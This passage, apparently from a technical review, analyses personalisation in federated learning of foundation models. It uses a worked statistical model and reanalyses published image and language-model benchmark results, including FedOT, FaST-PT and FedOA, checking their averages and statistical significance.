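A small statistical model gives a definite prediction. Each client has one true parameter, and these parameters vary around a common mean with variance $t$. Each client estimates its own parameter from its data, with noise of variance $s$. The $K$ clients average their estimates, and each then uses $(1-a)$ times the average plus $a$ times its own estimate. The global model has $a=0$, and purely local training has $a=1$. Error is the expected squared distance from the true parameter.

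The blend can also be written as the average plus $a$ times a step, where the step is the client's own estimate minus the average. The step has variance $(t+s)(1-1/K)$ and is uncorrelated with the average. For a new client, whose true parameter comes from the same population, the error is

$$E_{\text{new}} = t + \frac{t+s}{K} + a^2 (t+s)\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)$$

On the client's own data, the step is correlated with the parameter that the client wants to reach, which adds a term in $a$:

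$$E_{\text{own}} = t\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr) + \frac{s}{K} - 2at\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr) + a^2(t+s)\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)$$

With $K=4$, $t=1$ and $s=0.5$, the errors are as follows.

| Weight on own estimate, $a$ | Error on own data | Error on a new client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (global) | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.620 | 1.420 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 2/3 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 1 (local) | 0.500 | 2.500 |

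A little personalisation helps a client more than it harms performance on a new client. Moving $a$ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the error on a client's own data by 0.255 and raises the error on a new client by 0.045. A small step moves the model towards the client's own parameter on average, so the client's error falls in proportion to $a$. The step is unrelated to the new client's parameter, so movements towards and away from that parameter cancel on average. The new client's error therefore rises only by the squared length of the step, which grows with $a^2$.

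Own error is lowest at $a = t/(t+s)$, which is 2/3 here. At that point the added error on new clients has caught up with the reduction in own error, and both are 0.5. Setting $a = 1/3$ gives three quarters of that reduction with a quarter of the added error. Beyond 2/3 both errors rise because the client is fitting noise. Local training gives the same own error as $a = 1/3$ but a new-client error of 2.5 instead of 1.5.

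The best setting therefore depends on how the client will use its model. If a share $q$ of its future cases resemble its own data and the rest come from new clients, the total error is lowest at $a = q\,t/(t+s)$. For a client that expects $q = 0.9$, the best $a$ is 0.6 rather than 0.67.

In real methods, the distance penalty controls $a$. For a quadratic loss with unit curvature, a penalty of weight $\mu$ on the squared distance from the global model gives $a = 1/(1+\mu)$, so $a=0.2$ corresponds to $\mu=4$.

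### When averaging beats local training

In the worked model, averaging beats local training on a client's own data exactly when $t < s$, that is, when clients differ by less than the noise in their own estimates. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a much more general version for smooth, strongly convex losses. Suppose $K$ clients have about $n$ examples each, and let $R^2$ be the average squared distance of the clients' best parameters from their mean. Ignoring constants, the excess risk, meaning the loss above that of a client's best possible model, is at most

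- $1/(Kn) + R^2$ for FedAvg
- $1/n$ for local training.

Chen and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can guarantee better than $1/(Kn) + \min(R^2, 1/n)$ in the worst case. FedAvg reaches this limit when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and local training reaches it when $R^2$ is above, so one of the two is always optimal up to a constant factor. A federation can choose between them without knowing $R^2$ by running both and deploying the one with the lower test error.

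Chen and colleagues warn that the constant factor matters in practice. In the worked model, the best blend can reduce the error of the better simple method by almost half, and the advantage is largest when $t=s$. With four clients and $t=s=1$, both simple methods have an own error of 1 and the best blend has 0.625.

The threshold does not apply to new domains, because Chen and colleagues measure each client's risk on its own distribution. Using it for new domains can lead to the wrong choice. In the example above, $t$ is twice $s$, so a test on clients' own data would favour local training (0.5 against 0.875), although local models do far worse on a new client (2.5 against 1.375). In the worked model, the global model beats local training on new clients for any $t$ and $s$.

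Chen and colleagues conjectured that penalising the distance from a global model is also optimal, but their bound for that method did not reach the limit at intermediate levels of difference between clients. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, proved that the penalised objective reaches the limit for strongly convex losses. When clients differ a lot, their theorem calls for a penalty of at most the order of $1/(nR^2)$, which matches the worked model, where the best penalty for a client's own data is $s/t$. They also found that a weaker penalty needs less communication, which gives members a second reason to personalise more than would suit a newcomer. The paper's analysis again concerns each client's own risk.

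*Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) trains a separate model for each client, instead of a single global model, on a weighted combination of all clients' losses. The weights are learned from the data, and the method does not assume in advance that clients are similar. Its guarantees also concern each client's own distribution.

### Where the worked model fails

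For squared error, the average error of the $K$ blends on any new domain equals the error of the global average plus the spread of the blends around that average. In this setting, the average error of the personalised models is therefore never lower than the global model's error, although a single personalised model can do better than the global one.

Suppose four clients have estimates of $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and 3, and the new domain's true parameter is 3. The global average is 0, with a squared error of 9. At $a=0.2$ the first three clients' models each have a squared error of 10.24 and the fourth's has 5.76. The average error is 9.12, slightly worse than the global model's, although the fourth client's model is much better. Similarly, in the Office-Caltech10 test, the Caltech client's prompt did far better on the Amazon pictures than the other two clients' prompts.

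A method that chooses or mixes models for each input can exploit such a match. In the example, choosing the fourth client's purely local model would bring the error to zero. The difficulty is knowing which client to choose. Konstantinov and Lampert's method uses a small labelled sample from the new domain to estimate each discrepancy, and then picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_k p_k \hat d_k + \gamma \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{n_k}}$$

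A large $\gamma$ weights clients by how much data they have, as FedAvg does. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the client closest to the new domain. The new domain is then no longer strictly unseen, since some of its labels have influenced the model.

Adapters on foundation models also lack the convexity that makes the formulas exact. Averaging the parameters of two good adapters can produce a poor one, and accuracy does not behave like squared distance. The formulas are best used to predict the shape of the trade-off, in which the penalty starts small and then grows, and not the size of the gap in percentage points.

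In the worked model, the global average is the same whatever $a$ is. This suits methods like FedOA, which train the global adapter separately, but not methods that train shared and private parameters together. For linear time-series models, *Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity* (2026) shows that the private part has an estimation error of order $D_P/T$, where $T$ is the local sample size and $D_P$ reflects the private part's complexity. Adding clients does not reduce this error, and a fraction $m/N$ of it passes to the shared part, where $N$ is the number of clients and $m$ is a cap on personalisation. A looser cap therefore worsens the shared part, which is the only part a new client receives.

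Kong and colleagues use a theorem to argue, in the other direction, that restricting private transformations to rotations and reflections protects the shared classifier. They bound the difference between two clients' gradients by $2\tau(\kappa_i + \kappa_j)$, where $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $\kappa$, the condition number, measures how unevenly a transformation stretches space. Rotations have $\kappa = 1$, so their bound is the smallest, $4\tau$. But the classifier rescales every transformed vector to length one, so each gradient has a norm of at most $\sqrt2\,\tau$ and two gradients can differ by at most about $2.83\tau$ under any transformation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect rotations to generalise better. It also bounds gradients during training, not error on an unseen domain.

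## Leave-one-domain-out tests on image models

Private rotations could protect a shared classifier in practice even without a sound theorem to support them. Kong and colleagues tested their method, FedOT, on five image datasets with four domains each. Their baselines include zero-shot CLIP, a fully global version of FedOT and a personalised version without the rotation constraint. The results show how much personalisation helps on the participants' own domains and how it affects the shared classifier on an unseen one.

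### How FedOT works

All clients use the frozen image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide. It turns an image into a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. Client $i$ multiplies this vector by its private matrix $Q_i$, rescales the result to length one, and compares it with each class's row in the shared classifier $w_g$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\tau\, w_g\, \frac{Q_i h}{\lVert Q_i h\rVert}\right)$$

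The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. At the start, the rows of $w_g$ are CLIP's text vectors for the class names and $Q_i$ is the identity matrix, so the untrained model is zero-shot CLIP. Each client trains both $w_g$ and $Q_i$ but sends only its copy of $w_g$ to the server, which takes a plain average. With the seven classes of PACS, each client sends 3,584 numbers per round.

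To keep $Q_i$ a rotation, each client trains an unrestricted matrix $X_i$ and computes $Q_i$ from it:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(X_i - X_i^{\top}\bigr), \qquad Q_i = (I + R_i)(I - R_i)^{-1}$$

This formula, the Cayley transform, gives a rotation for any $X_i$. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so two images that CLIP places close together stay close together. Kong and colleagues also argue that rotations reduce conflict between clients. The server averages the classifiers that clients fit to their own transformed vectors, and transformations that stretch space unevenly could make those classifiers diverge.

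FedOT(+B), a variant of FedOT, divides the 512 dimensions into equal blocks and rotates each block separately, which leaves fewer parameters to fit. A rotation of the whole space has 130,816 free parameters, compared with 32,512 for four blocks and 256 for 256 blocks. Kong and colleagues used 256 blocks for FEMNIST, four for TerraIncognita, and one for the other three datasets, where FedOT(+B) is the same as plain FedOT.

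### The averages

The comparison includes four other trained models. In the all-global version of FedOT, clients share the transformation as well as the classifier, so they all end up with the same model. FedLT keeps each client's transformation private but lets it be any linear transformation. PromptFL applies FedAvg to prompts and, in the version below, learns four text vectors. FedAdapter is another baseline.

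FEMNIST contains handwritten digits, and each of its four domains is one writer. Office-Home has everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and TerraIncognita has wildlife pictures from four locations. The dataset columns below give $G$, the average accuracy on the left-out domains, and the last column gives $P$, the average accuracy on the participating domains.

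| Model | FEMNIST | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | TerraIncognita | Average $G$ | Average $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 48.2 | 94.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 19.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| PromptFL | 96.3 | 94.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 37.5 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| All-global | 93.3 | 94.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 32.7 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
| FedAdapter | 96.1 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 38.3 | 78.0 | 86.9 |
| FedLT | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 29.9 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
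| FedOT | 94.2 | 94.5 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 29.6 | 76.3 | 86.8 |
| FedOT(+B) | 97.5 | 94.5 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 37.9 | 78.7 | 88.6 |

The table uses recomputed averages because some of those printed by Kong and colleagues do not match their own scores. They give zero-shot CLIP an average $G$ of 67.31, but its five scores average 64.27, so the gain from fine-tuning on unseen domains is about three points larger than it would be with the printed average. FedLT's printed averages are too low and do not fit the formula for $C$. Its scores give a $G$ of 75.14 and a $P$ of 88.65. With the printed averages, FedOT(+B) beats FedLT on both $G$ and $P$, but with the recomputed ones the two tie on $P$, with FedLT ahead by less than a tenth of a point.

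The appendix has another error, which affects the $P$ scores of FedLT and FedAdapter. In the PACS run that leaves out sketches, FedLT's entry for photographs is 85.48 with a standard deviation of 0.70, which is exactly its score on the left-out sketches. Nearly every other CLIP-based model scores above 99 on photographs. The same error occurs in a few other runs. The $P$ averages for these two models in the table therefore come from their $C$ and $G$ scores, which determine $P$.

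FedLT and the all-global version show the trade-off that the worked model in the previous section predicts. FedLT is 4.6 points better than the all-global version on participating domains and 1.5 points worse on unseen ones. FedOT(+B) appears to avoid the trade-off, since it beats the all-global version by 4.5 points on $P$ and 2.1 points on $G$, but its transformation is both private and split into blocks. Plain FedOT, which differs from the all-global version only in keeping the transformation private, gains 2.7 points on $P$ and loses 0.2 points on $G$, so a private rotation seems to have little effect on the shared classifier. Kong and colleagues did not run an all-global version with blocks, which would show whether the blocks alone explain the higher $G$.

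PromptFL has no private part and only a few thousand trainable parameters, yet its $G$ is within 0.7 points of FedOT(+B)'s. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations* (2025), PromptFL was ahead, with an average $G$ of 78.8 compared with 77.8 for FedOT(+B).

### The same results by dataset

The average trade-off between FedLT and the all-global version hides large differences between datasets.

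| Dataset | FedLT's gain on participating domains | FedLT's change on left-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | +3.3 | −4.6 |
| PACS | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Office-Home | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| VLCS | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| TerraIncognita | +14.2 | −2.8 |
| Average | +4.6 | −1.5 |

Wildlife pictures account for nearly two thirds of the gain, and handwritten digits for nearly two thirds of the net loss. On Office-Home, clients gain a good deal from a private transformation, and the shared classifier loses very little. On VLCS, the shared classifier improves slightly. The average therefore does not reliably predict the result on any one dataset.

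PACS leaves almost no room for a difference in either direction. Zero-shot CLIP scores 94.36 and the all-global version 94.55, while the spread over three seeds is about half a point. Without fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classifies 99.6% of the photographs, 96.9% of the cartoons and 95.4% of the art paintings, perhaps because its pretraining data included similar pictures. Only sketches, at 85.6%, leave much to gain, and fine-tuning on the other three domains does not help, as the all-global version scores 85.1% on them.

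The all-global version beats zero-shot CLIP by only 0.7 points on VLCS and 1.9 on Office-Home. Most of the VLCS gain comes from SUN09, a collection of scenes, where fine-tuning raises the score from 71.0% to 76.7%. On the LabelMe collection, fine-tuning lowers the score from 65.2% to 61.8%, and on Caltech101 zero-shot CLIP already gets every picture right.

Most of the change in accuracy is on FEMNIST and TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP scores only 48.2% and 19.1%. Both datasets have problems. The FEMNIST accuracies in the earlier version are all multiples of 1/98 or 1/104, so each writer seems to have about a hundred test images, and one image changes accuracy by about one percentage point. FedLT loses 9.9 and 6.9 points on two of the four FEMNIST writers, but only 0.2 and 1.3 on the other two.

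On TerraIncognita, FedLT's shared classifier scores 2.8 points below the all-global model on average, but this gap is too small to mean much given how much the results vary. The classifier is about 9 points worse on two locations, 7 points better on a third, and level on the fourth. Plain FedOT's score of 30.7% on one location has a standard deviation of 12.2 over the three seeds. The two versions of the paper also give opposite results for FedOT(+B), which is about three points worse than plain FedOT in the earlier version (31.9 against 34.8) and eight points better in the later one. A different choice of blocks could explain part of this change.

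The rotation constraint matters on only one dataset. Plain FedOT beats FedLT on unseen FEMNIST writers by 5.5 points, but the two differ by at most 0.6 on the other four datasets. In an earlier version of the paper, Kong and colleagues measured the condition number of FedLT's unconstrained matrices, which would be 1 for a rotation. It ended between about 20 and 43 on FEMNIST and stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 on PACS and TerraIncognita. They attribute FedLT's weaker result on FEMNIST to this distortion. The learning rate offers a simpler explanation, since they set it to 0.001 on FEMNIST and 0.00005 on the other datasets. With steps twenty times smaller, the matrices stay near the identity, so the constraint has little effect.

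The earlier version also includes a test showing that $P$ can be a misleading guide to $G$. Kong and colleagues initialised the classifier randomly instead of with CLIP's text vectors. On PACS, accuracy on participating domains barely changed (96.9% against 96.7%), but accuracy on left-out domains dropped from 94.7% to 90.9%. On VLCS, left-out accuracy dropped by five points and participating accuracy by less than two. CLIP's text vectors encode general information about classes such as dogs and chairs, and a classifier trained from scratch on three styles can do as well on those styles without it.

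### What Kong and colleagues scored on the unseen domain

None of these numbers is a held-out gap, because only the server's model is tested on the left-out domain. According to the earlier version, the server keeps its transformation fixed at the identity throughout training, so no client's $Q_i$ processes an image from that domain.

FedLT's lower $G$ means that training alongside private transformations can produce a somewhat worse shared classifier, not that personalised models do worse than a global one on new domains.

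There is also a reason to think that the unrotated classifier could be a poor stand-in for the personalised models. Take any rotation $S$, replace every client's $Q_i$ with $SQ_i$, and replace the classifier $w_g$ with $w_gS^{\top}$. Because $S^{\top}S = I$, the two changes cancel:

$$w_g S^{\top}\, S Q_i h = w_g Q_i h$$

Every participating client makes the same predictions as before, so the two solutions have the same training loss. The new client's predictions change, however, because the server's model applies $w_gS^{\top}$ to an unrotated $h$. Only the starting point and the small steps keep the classifier aligned with CLIP's original vectors.

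Unconstrained matrices have even more of this freedom, since any invertible matrix can replace $S$ without changing the predicted class. Splitting the space into 256 blocks removes nearly all of it. On FEMNIST, where the gaps between methods are largest, FedOT(+B) scores 97.5, plain FedOT 94.2 and FedLT 88.7. Differences in this freedom might explain that order, whereas the gradient theorem does not predict a difference between the three.

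A client's own $Q_i$ at least matches the classifier it trained with, so the personalised models might do better on the left-out domain than $G$ suggests. They might also do worse, because each rotation fits one style. Kong and colleagues could have tested this with the models they already had, by running each client's model on the left-out domain and averaging the three scores. Among the image studies discussed so far, only that of Cui and colleagues does this, with prompts on Office-Caltech10.

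A new domain has more to gain from joining the federation than from the choice between the two shared models. Kong and colleagues use the same test images for a domain whether or not it takes part, so $G$ and $P$ for the all-global model are directly comparable. That model scores 76.6 on a domain that took no part and 84.1 on the same domain when it did. On TerraIncognita the scores are 32.7 and 59.2. Both gaps are much larger than the 1.5 points that FedLT loses on unseen domains.

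Federation matters less for existing members. In a local-only version of FedOT, where each client trains its own classifier and transformation, clients average 84.6 on their own domains, against 86.8 with a shared classifier. Nearly all of this gain comes from FEMNIST and Office-Home. On PACS and VLCS, local training is within 0.3 points of FedOT. Clients there could get nearly all of their high $P$ without sharing anything, so $P$ on these datasets is a poor measure of how well a method combines knowledge from several domains.

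### One shared model for unseen domains

Other researchers assume that new domains need a shared model and try to improve that model. Qi and colleagues do so in a single round of communication with a method called GPR-NIAM. In ordinary prompt tuning, CLIP's text encoder receives learned vectors alongside words such as "a photo of a dog". In each layer, every position can draw on the positions before it, so the learned vectors change how the encoder represents the words. GPR-NIAM prevents this by letting only the last position, whose output becomes the text vector for the class, draw on both the learned vectors and the words. It also adds a weight that increases this position's attention to the words.

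In the second part of the method, each client averages its image vectors for each class several times, with different random weights, and sends the averages to the server along with its prompt. The server then trains the combined prompt to match these averages to the right classes. The averages give the server more information about the clients' images than prompts alone would, so GPR-NIAM has an advantage over methods that share only prompts.

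Qi and colleagues use CLIP ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches, and report these leave-one-domain-out averages.

| Model | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.1 | 81.9 |
| PromptFL | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| PromptFL with blocked attention only | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| PromptFL with server training only | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| GPR-NIAM on PromptFL | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| GPR-NIAM on TCP, another prompt method | 81.2 | 85.8 |

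The gains over zero-shot CLIP are largest on domains where CLIP is weak. The TCP version raises accuracy from 62.3% to 72.1% on Office-Home's clip art and from 43.1% to 56.3% on DomainNet's Quickdraw doodles. DomainNet's real photographs leave little room for improvement, as zero-shot CLIP already gets 98.6% right. Both parts of the method help. On Office-Home, they gain 2.7 and 3.4 points over PromptFL separately and 5.4 points together, slightly less than the sum of the two.

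The comparison also includes two methods with private prompts, PromptFolio and DP-FPL, which score 77.9 and 76.1 on Office-Home, somewhat better than PromptFL. The table has one score per method, with no separate figures for shared and private prompts, so it does not show whether personalisation helped on unseen domains. Training for only one round also puts these methods at a disadvantage, because they use the global prompt to steer the private ones and have no global prompt until the second round.

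Wu and colleagues' method, FedDSPG, instead uses a shared generator to give each image its own prompt. Clients first learn prompts made of four general vectors and four specific to their own domain. They then train the generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated prompts from the learned ones. The generator is trained to produce prompts that the discriminator misclassifies as learned.

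With ViT-B/16, FedDSPG scores 85.3 on Office-Home, 75.6 on DomainNet and 97.4 on PACS, against 82.3, 71.3 and 96.7 for PromptFL. Most of the gain on Office-Home comes from the generator. Without it, FedDSPG scores 82.5, and with a generator that produces prompts without domain vectors, it scores 84.6. The private, domain-specific part of the prompt therefore adds 0.7 points on unseen domains in Office-Home.

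These gains are hard to trust for two reasons. First, Wu and colleagues tried eleven values of a coefficient that smooths the prompts between rounds, and accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 85.3%. The best score equals the headline result on Office-Home, which suggests that they chose the coefficient by its accuracy on the left-out domains. The lowest score would put FedDSPG slightly behind the best baseline, at 83.6%. Second, the baselines on DomainNet are inconsistent. Two standard prompt-tuning methods score 12.1% and 16.4% on Quickdraw, while a federated visual-prompt method scores 54.8% with the same encoder. Wu and colleagues took some baseline results from the original papers and reproduced others from code, so the results may not come from the same setup.

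They also have no zero-shot baseline, which matters most in their hardest test, where they trained on DomainNet and tested on other datasets. FedDSPG scored 79.8 on Office-Home and 93.0 on PACS, ahead of the best baseline's 75.6 and 90.7. Kong and colleagues reported zero-shot scores of 79.2 and 94.4 with ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. The prompts and test splits differ, so the comparison is rough, but training on six domains of DomainNet may well have made CLIP no better on Office-Home and worse on PACS.

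Comparing results across these papers is risky. Zero-shot CLIP scores 74.1 on Office-Home in Qi and colleagues' tests and 79.2 in Kong and colleagues', even though Qi and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which is usually the more accurate encoder. With that same encoder, PromptFL scores 75.2 in Qi and colleagues' tests and 82.3 in Wu and colleagues'. This seven-point gap is larger than GPR-NIAM's advantage over PromptFL. Differences in wording, data splits and the number of rounds can evidently change a baseline's score more than a new method improves on it.

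### Reusing clients' private prompts

The work discussed so far either leaves out the private parts on a new domain or doesn't report how they perform there. *Multi-Modal Style Transfer-based Prompt Tuning for Efficient Federated Domain Generalization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses them directly. Its method, FaST-PT, gives each client a global prompt, which the server averages every round, and a domain prompt, which stays with the client during training and goes to the server after the last round.

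The clients also train a small shared classifier that estimates how much a picture resembles each training domain. For a picture from a new domain, the model uses these estimates as weights to combine the domain prompts, then attaches the result to the global prompt. A sketch, for example, might get a prompt that draws mostly on cartoons and a little on art paintings. Because every new client can use the domain prompts, a hospital or company that wants to keep its adaptation private could not take part.

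To train the global prompt and the domain classifier, each client also simulates the other clients' styles. It has only a short description of each of their domains, such as "a sketch of a". For each domain, it trains a small network that moves its own image vectors in the same direction that CLIP's text vector moves when "a photo of a tiger" becomes "a sketch of a tiger". A second loss trains the network so that CLIP still classifies the moved vector as a tiger. No pictures or image summaries leave the client.

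With ViT-L/14, a larger encoder, FaST-PT averages 98.2 on PACS and 85.5 on VLCS, against 92.7 and 80.8 for PromptFL. On ten-class subsets of Office-Home and DomainNet, it scores 97.5 and 89.2, against 93.8 and 82.5 for PromptFL. Chen and colleagues also ablated the method on PACS, which gives some evidence of what private prompts can do on their own.

| Parts used, on left-out PACS domains | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
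|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global prompt only | 91.2 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| Mixed domain prompts only | 85.5 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| Global prompt with simulated styles | 92.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Both prompts, no simulated styles | 96.0 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| Full method | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 98.2 |

The mixed domain prompts do worse than the global prompt on all four left-out domains, by 4.9 points on average. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring a held-out gap. It isn't strictly one, because a mixture weighted for each picture should usually suit a new domain better than any one client's prompt, which might trail the global prompt by more.

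Yet the two kinds of prompt together beat the global prompt alone by 4.5 points. This would suggest that clients' private prompts hold something useful for new domains, as long as a shared prompt comes with them. The baseline makes this less certain, because the global prompt alone averages 92.6%, while Kong and colleagues' much smaller CLIP scores 94.4% on the same dataset without fine-tuning. On the dataset's photographs, the gap is 94.5% to 99.6%. If training a global prompt made the encoder perform worse, some of the gain from adding domain prompts may only restore CLIP's original performance. The global prompt alone should also behave much like PromptFL, and their averages agree, but on sketches they differ by ten points, at 93.6% and 83.8%. Chen and colleagues do not report a zero-shot score for ViT-L/14, which would show how much of the 98.2% comes from the encoder.

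## Leave-one-task-out tests on language models

Most of the image experiments scored only a shared part of the model on the left-out domain. *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* instead scores the personalised models themselves and compares them with the global model, both on families of language tasks that no client trained on.

The test described earlier uses four Flan task families and six clients in every run. The clients adapt LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Each client trains a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices, which help determine which other words the model uses when processing each word and what information it takes from them. All six clients take part in each of the 20 rounds and go through their 1,000 training examples twice per round.

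### How FedOA trains a private adapter

In FedOA, each client keeps two LoRA adapters. It trains one on its own data and sends it to the server for averaging, exactly as in FedIT. The other never leaves the client and carries over from one round to the next. Client $k$ trains this private adapter to minimise

$$F_k(\Phi_k) + \lambda\, D\bigl(\Phi_k(x), \Phi_g(x)\bigr)$$

Here $F_k$ is the ordinary loss on the client's data. $\Phi_k(x)$ is the feature vector the model produces for input $x$ with the private adapter, and $\Phi_g(x)$ is the one it produces with the latest global adapter. $D$ is the Euclidean distance and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A client with film reviews can learn to classify them better than the global model does, but its total loss increases as its features for those reviews move away from the global model's.

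Other methods usually penalise the distance between the adapters' parameters. With LoRA, that can penalise changes that don't affect the model. If a client doubles every number in $B$ and halves every number in $A$, the product $BA$ stays the same and so does the model. The feature distance is therefore zero, even though the parameter distance is large.

*Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* also says that the feature penalty needs less storage and computation than a parameter penalty, because feature vectors are much smaller than adapters. The saving in computation is doubtful, because the client has to run its inputs through the model again with the global adapter to get the global features, whereas a parameter penalty only needs a subtraction.

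### The baselines and their scores

FedOA has two single-model baselines and four personalised ones:

- The centralised model trains one adapter for 10 epochs on the pooled data of the six clients.
- FedIT is the global model.
- In FedLoRA, each client continues to train the final global adapter on its own data.
- In pFedMe, each client trains a private adapter with a penalty on its parameters' distance from the global ones.
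- PERADA uses the same kind of penalty. The original method also refines the global adapter by distillation (training one model to imitate others), but this experiment leaves that part out.
- FedSDR tries to make each client rely on features whose relation to the answer is the same everywhere. The experiment leaves out the part of it that acts on the model's head, because the head is frozen.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on the left-out family. For the five personalised methods, each score is an average over the six clients' models. The last column is the average held-out gap.

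| Method | Entailment | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Reading comprehension | Average | Gap to FedIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 41.75 | 76.87 | 43.38 | 64.05 | 56.51 | −1.85 |
| FedIT (global) | 43.00 | 80.63 | 43.63 | 66.17 | 58.36 | |
| FedLoRA | 41.03 | 78.48 | 43.83 | 64.57 | 56.98 | −1.38 |
| PERADA | 36.86 | 76.45 | 44.24 | 52.36 | 52.48 | −5.88 |
| pFedMe | 37.32 | 75.99 | 44.53 | 50.81 | 52.16 | −6.20 |
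| FedSDR | 36.70 | 66.90 | 43.43 | 41.85 | 47.22 | −11.14 |
| FedOA | 39.73 | 82.63 | 45.86 | 67.96 | 59.05 | +0.69 |

Four of the five personalised methods do worse than the global model on average. FedLoRA gives the cleanest measure of the loss from local training, because its clients start from the same kind of global adapter as FedIT and then continue training. It scores 1.4 points lower than FedIT. The larger losses of pFedMe, PERADA and FedSDR are harder to interpret, since these methods also differ from FedIT in how they train the shared adapter. Without its distillation step, PERADA is nearly the same method as pFedMe. Their scores differ by at most 1.6 points on any family, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

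### The gap by task

The gap depends heavily on the task. On reading comprehension, pFedMe scores 15.4 points below the global model and FedSDR 24.3 points below. On paraphrase, pFedMe is 0.9 points ahead, and no personalised method is more than 0.2 points behind. pFedMe's average gap of −6.2 points therefore doesn't describe its result on any of the four tasks very well.

One likely reason for the large losses on reading comprehension is that its answers are phrases or names. When that family is left out, the clients train on entailment, sentiment and paraphrase, where the right answer always comes from a short fixed list. A private adapter trained only on film reviews may learn to answer everything with "positive" or "negative", which would score zero on a question about a news article. The averaged adapter is built from training on several kinds of list, which may keep it closer to the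 pretrained model's tendency to answer the question. Reading a sample of the models' wrong answers would test this explanation.

The appendix also reports the methods' scores on the participants' own entailment, sentiment and paraphrase tasks. These are the three task families used in training when reading comprehension is left out, so the scores presumably come from that run, and the gain on local tasks can be compared directly with the gap on the held-out task.

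| Method | Local gain, average over three families | Held-out gap on reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| FedLoRA | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| PERADA | +2.5 | −13.8 |
| pFedMe | +1.8 | −15.4 |
| FedSDR | +1.3 | −24.3 |
| FedOA | +2.2 | +1.8 |

The local gains are small and similar, but the held-out gaps span 26 points. A client that compared these methods on its own data could hardly tell which would fail on a new task. PERADA, for example, has the highest local gain but loses almost 14 points on reading comprehension.

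Nearly all of the local gain comes from entailment and paraphrase. On sentiment, the personalised models score from 0.75 points below the global model to 0.5 points above it.

In the worked model of partial personalisation, the loss on new clients exceeds a client's gain on its own data only when the client goes past its own optimum and starts to fit noise. Three of the five methods here lose many times more on the unseen task than they gain on the training tasks. Overfitting could be part of the reason, since each client goes through its 1,000 examples up to 40 times. But a larger loss than in the worked model is not surprising, because reading comprehension is a different kind of task from the three in training, while the model's new clients differ from the others only in degree.

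### FedOA's lead over the global model

FedOA is the only personalised method that beats the global model on average, and *Federated Adapter on Foundation Models* describes this as "slightly better average performance". The lead is too small and uneven to show that FedOA's personalised models are better on new tasks.

The right comparison is paired, because both methods face the same four families. FedOA minus FedIT is −3.27 on entailment, +2.00 on sentiment, +2.23 on paraphrase and +1.79 on reading comprehension. With a standard deviation of 2.64 between these differences, the mean and its standard error are

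$$\bar d = \frac{-3.27 + 2.00 + 2.23 + 1.79}{4} = 0.69, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{2.64}{\sqrt{4}} = 1.32$$

The lead of 0.69 is about half its standard error. With only four differences, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −3.5 to +4.9, and it is approximate because runs with overlapping training families aren't independent. If the differences kept the same spread, a lead of this size would need about 59 task families to reach twice its standard error, and Flan has only a little over 60 datasets in total.

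The error bars in the results table are much smaller, mostly between 0.1 and 1.4 points, because they measure something else, apparently the spread over two runs. Each family has 400 test examples, so one example changes a score by 0.25 points, and an average over two runs should be a multiple of 0.125. All six FedIT and centralised scores on entailment, sentiment and paraphrase fit this pattern after rounding.

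Repeating a run changes things like the adapter's random starting values and the order of the examples, but not which families are in the test. Assuming two runs, the error bars imply a standard error of about 0.45 for FedOA's average lead, a third of the figure from the paired comparison. The smaller figure would be the right one for someone who only cares about these four families. A new member of a federation will bring a fifth family, so it needs to account for the variation between families.

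By the same paired test, none of the losses in the table is statistically significant either, even FedSDR's 11 points, because four families are too few for an effect that varies so much. The evidence that the losses are real is their consistency. The other four personalised methods all lose on entailment, sentiment and reading comprehension. The appendix has two further tests, one of which omits FedSDR, and every personalised method included in them also loses.

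One of these tests repeats the experiment with 30 clients instead of six. The other replaces the language model with a vision transformer and leaves out one Office-Home domain at a time, with one client for each of the other three. It, too, scores the personalised models on the left-out domain.

| Method | Average gap, 6 clients | Average gap, 30 clients | Average gap, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
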